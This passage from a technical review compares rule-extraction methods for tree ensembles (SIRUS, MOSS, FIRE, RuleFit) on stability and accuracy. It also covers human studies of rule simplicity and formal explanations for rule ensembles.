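The comparison included none of the integer-programming selectors, because the researchers considered only methods from three earlier reviews and their extensions, and required R software that worked with their forests. The closest link to that comparison is Haddouchi and Berrado's test of Forest-ORE against STEL, the list-building part of inTrees. Forest-ORE's predictions matched the forest's only slightly more often than STEL's did, and this result doesn't show how the other selectors would have ranked.

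### Measuring stability

The twelve-method study did not measure stability, although its authors recommend doing so. Someone who draws conclusions from ten rules needs to know whether a slightly different sample would have produced the same ten. The usual measure is the Dice-Sørensen index, which compares two lists of rules:

stability = 2 × (number of rules in both lists) / (length of first list + length of second list).

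Two lists of ten rules with six in common score 0.6. In practice, researchers run the method on each training set of a ten-fold cross-validation and average the score over all pairs of lists. Any two of these training sets share eight ninths of their samples, so the average measures how much the rules change when the data changes slightly. Two independent samples would probably give less similar lists.

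The index counts only exact matches. In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) show that if the variables are continuous and a tree can split anywhere between two data points, rule lists from independent samples almost surely share no rules. For their comparisons, they therefore first divided each variable's values into ranges.

Even then, the index counts "income ≤ 30" and "income ≤ 35" as entirely different rules, so a low score can exaggerate how much a reader's interpretation would change. The index also ignores the rules' weights, so it can miss changes in them even when the score is high.

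### SIRUS: keeping the rules that recur

SIRUS treats the trees of a forest as repeated analyses of slightly different data. A rule that appears in many of them probably does not depend on a few particular samples. The method has five steps:

1. Find the nine values that divide each numerical variable into ten equally large groups, and grow a forest that may split only at these values.
2. Turn every node into a rule and calculate the share of trees that contain it.
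3. Keep the rules whose share exceeds a threshold p₀.
4. Delete any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones.
5. Combine the remaining rules into a prediction.

Each SIRUS rule also makes a prediction for the samples that do not satisfy it, so "income ≤ 30" and "income > 30" contain the same information, and SIRUS keeps only one. In classification, SIRUS averages all the rules' outputs with equal weight. For numerical outcomes, it fits non-negative weights with a ridge penalty, which spreads weight over similar rules instead of choosing between them as the lasso does.

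The shares in step 2 are estimates, so SIRUS typically grows about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest. It stops adding trees when a second run on the same data would reproduce 95% of the selected rules on average. RuleFit and Node Harvest can produce quite different lists of rules when rerun on the same data.

SIRUS selected seven rules from data on 887 Titanic passengers. One gives men a 19% chance of survival and women 74%. Another gives passengers in first or second class 95% if they were women, and everybody else 25%. On average, the rule lists from two training sets shared five or six of their seven rules. The rules ranked a random survivor below a random victim 17% of the time, compared with 13% for a forest.

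Bénard and colleagues tested the version for numerical outcomes on eight data sets. The table shows averages over these.

| Method | Rules | Stability | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | | | 0.35 |
| RuleFit | 33 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Node Harvest | 38 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| SIRUS | 8 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Single pruned tree | 14 | | 0.47 |

SIRUS was by far the most stable and had the shortest lists. Bénard and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to Node Harvest's and slightly below RuleFit's, but the loss of accuracy varies a lot between datasets. On the diabetes data, 12 rules left 56% of the variance unexplained, almost the same as the forest's 55%. On the Boston house values, SIRUS left 30% unexplained and RuleFit 16%. On average, SIRUS was barely more accurate than a single tree. Allowing it about 50 rules lowered the unexplained variance to 42%, but a list that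 long is hard to read.

Bénard and colleagues also prove that the probability of SIRUS selecting the same rules from independent samples approaches 1 as the sample size grows. The theorem does not specify how large a sample is enough, and it does not cover accuracy.

The accuracy problem comes from step 3, which selects rules only by how often they occur. A rule with three or more conditions rarely recurs exactly, because every extra split is another chance for the trees to differ. SIRUS therefore selects mostly rules with one or two conditions and may miss a smaller group of observations that matters for the prediction.

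### MOSS: trading stability for accuracy

MOSS uses the same shares as SIRUS but also considers how well the rules fit the data. Let πⱼ be the share of trees that contain rule j, fⱼ(x) the rule's prediction and wⱼ its weight. The model is:

- minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(xᵢ))² + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ²
- subject to Σⱼ πⱼzⱼ ≥ ε,
- Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ k,
- (1 − zⱼ)wⱼ = 0 for every rule j,
- with every zⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

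The first constraint sets a minimum, ε, for the combined frequency of the chosen rules, and k is the maximum number of rules. Suppose k is 2 and three rules occur in 60%, 50% and 45% of the trees. With ε = 1.10, the solver has to take the two most frequent rules, as SIRUS would. With ε = 1.05, it may replace the second rule with the third if this reduces the error. Solving the problem for several ε values shows how much accuracy improves with each loss of stability.

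The solver removes the weights and adds cutting planes, as in Liu and colleagues' method for limiting the number and length of rules. The objective does not depend on ε, so cutting planes from one problem remain valid in the next. With 5,000 samples and 500 candidate rules, reusing these planes reduced the time for 100 values of ε from over nine minutes to 58 seconds.

Liu compared the methods on 30 numerical data sets, with 15 rules each. The table shows averages over the data sets.

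| Method | R² on new samples | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| MOSS, high ε | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| MOSS, medium ε | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| FIRE | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| RuleFit | 0.54 | 0.37 |

With a high ε, MOSS was more accurate than SIRUS on all 30 data sets. Liu calls the two methods functionally identical in stability on 24 of them, because their scores differ by less than one standard error. But SIRUS had the higher stability score on 28 of the 30, which is unlikely to be chance, so MOSS loses some stability. The trade-off still looks good, since relaxing ε slightly brings most of the gain in accuracy. Relaxing it further to a medium value adds almost nothing to R² and reduces stability much more.

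FIRE was more accurate than MOSS with a high ε on 23 data sets, mostly by a small amount, but was about half as stable. Their average R² was equal because MOSS did much better on a few small data sets.

SIRUS scored lower on stability here than in its developers' tests. The data sets differ, and Liu used a new implementation with the number of rules fixed at 15, whereas the original chooses p₀ partly to make the rule list stable.

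The trade-off matters in a study that uses 18,000 feather samples to explain seabirds' positions in the food chain. A forest had an R² of 0.58, while ten SIRUS rules reached only 0.30, too low to support reliable conclusions. FIRE reached 0.59, but none of its rules appeared in every repeated analysis. MOSS reached 0.57, and five of its rules appeared every time. One of these linked heavier fishing to a lower position in the food chain for one species, the brown noddy. Because the rule recurred, it is less likely to be an accident of the sample, but it could still reflect a bias that affects the whole data set.

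### Do fewer and shorter rules help people?

Vidal and Ferry describe simplicity as a widely used practical proxy for transparency. Experiments with people support the proxy only in part.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of unordered rule sets in controlled experiments. Participants in two domains had to work out a rule set's prediction, check a proposed prediction, or decide whether a change to the input would alter the result. Larger rule sets slowed participants down, but newly defined concepts that they had to keep in mind slowed them down more. Repeating the same variables in several rules had little effect. A count of rules and conditions therefore measures only part of the effort of using a rule set. It also omits the arithmetic that RuleFit and FIRE require, which these experiments did not test because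 their rules had no weights.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2020) found no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. The study collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers, who compared the plausibility of rules. These results are a poor reason to lengthen rules, because an extra condition can make a rule sound more convincing even if it adds nothing to the prediction. But they do suggest that a penalty on length will not by itself make people accept a rule.

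The evidence on overlap between rules is indirect. The 2016 user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues supports unordered rules like Forest-ORE's over ordered lists like those of inTrees, but it does not show how much overlap readers can handle.

### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

A bank may want to tell a customer which facts were enough to decide the case. A formal explanation gives a set of variable values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other variables. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee. For example, if an income of 20 and debts of 8 guarantee a prediction of default, the customer's age cannot change it.

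To find such a set, an algorithm starts with all the applicant's values and tries to drop them one by one. Each time, a solver searches for an input that keeps the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If it finds one, the algorithm puts the dropped value back. The search becomes slow when an ensemble has thousands of paths.

*Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared boosted trees with ensembles of weighted rules. On 21 tabular data sets, both had a test accuracy of about 93%, but the tree ensembles averaged 401 distinct paths and the rule ensembles 130 rules. Computing an explanation took 0.72 seconds for the trees and 0.09 seconds for the rules. A second approach rounds the rules' weights to two decimal places, so the solver only has to solve yes-or-no problems instead of finding an optimum. This cut the time to 0.02 seconds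 with almost no loss of accuracy.

The advantage was less clear on images of handwritten digits, where the models had between 10,000 and 20,000 paths or rules. Without rounding, explanations took 48 to 86 minutes on average for the tree ensembles and 38 to 87 minutes for the rule ensembles. With weights rounded to one decimal place, the averages fell to between 39 seconds and six minutes for trees and 13 to 33 seconds for rules. Most of the gain therefore came from rounding, which barely affected the trees' accuracy but lowered that of the rule ensembles by two to five percentage points. With two decimal places, the rule ensembles kept their accuracy and needed 9 to 27 minutes on average, while most explanations of the tree ensembles did not finish within two hours.

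Hu and colleagues used a program that learns rules directly, so they did not test rules extracted from trees. A short extracted list should also be quick to explain, because the solver has far fewer rules to consider. But the guarantee would apply to the list's prediction. Wherever the list and the original ensemble disagree, the explanation would be for a decision that the ensemble did not make.
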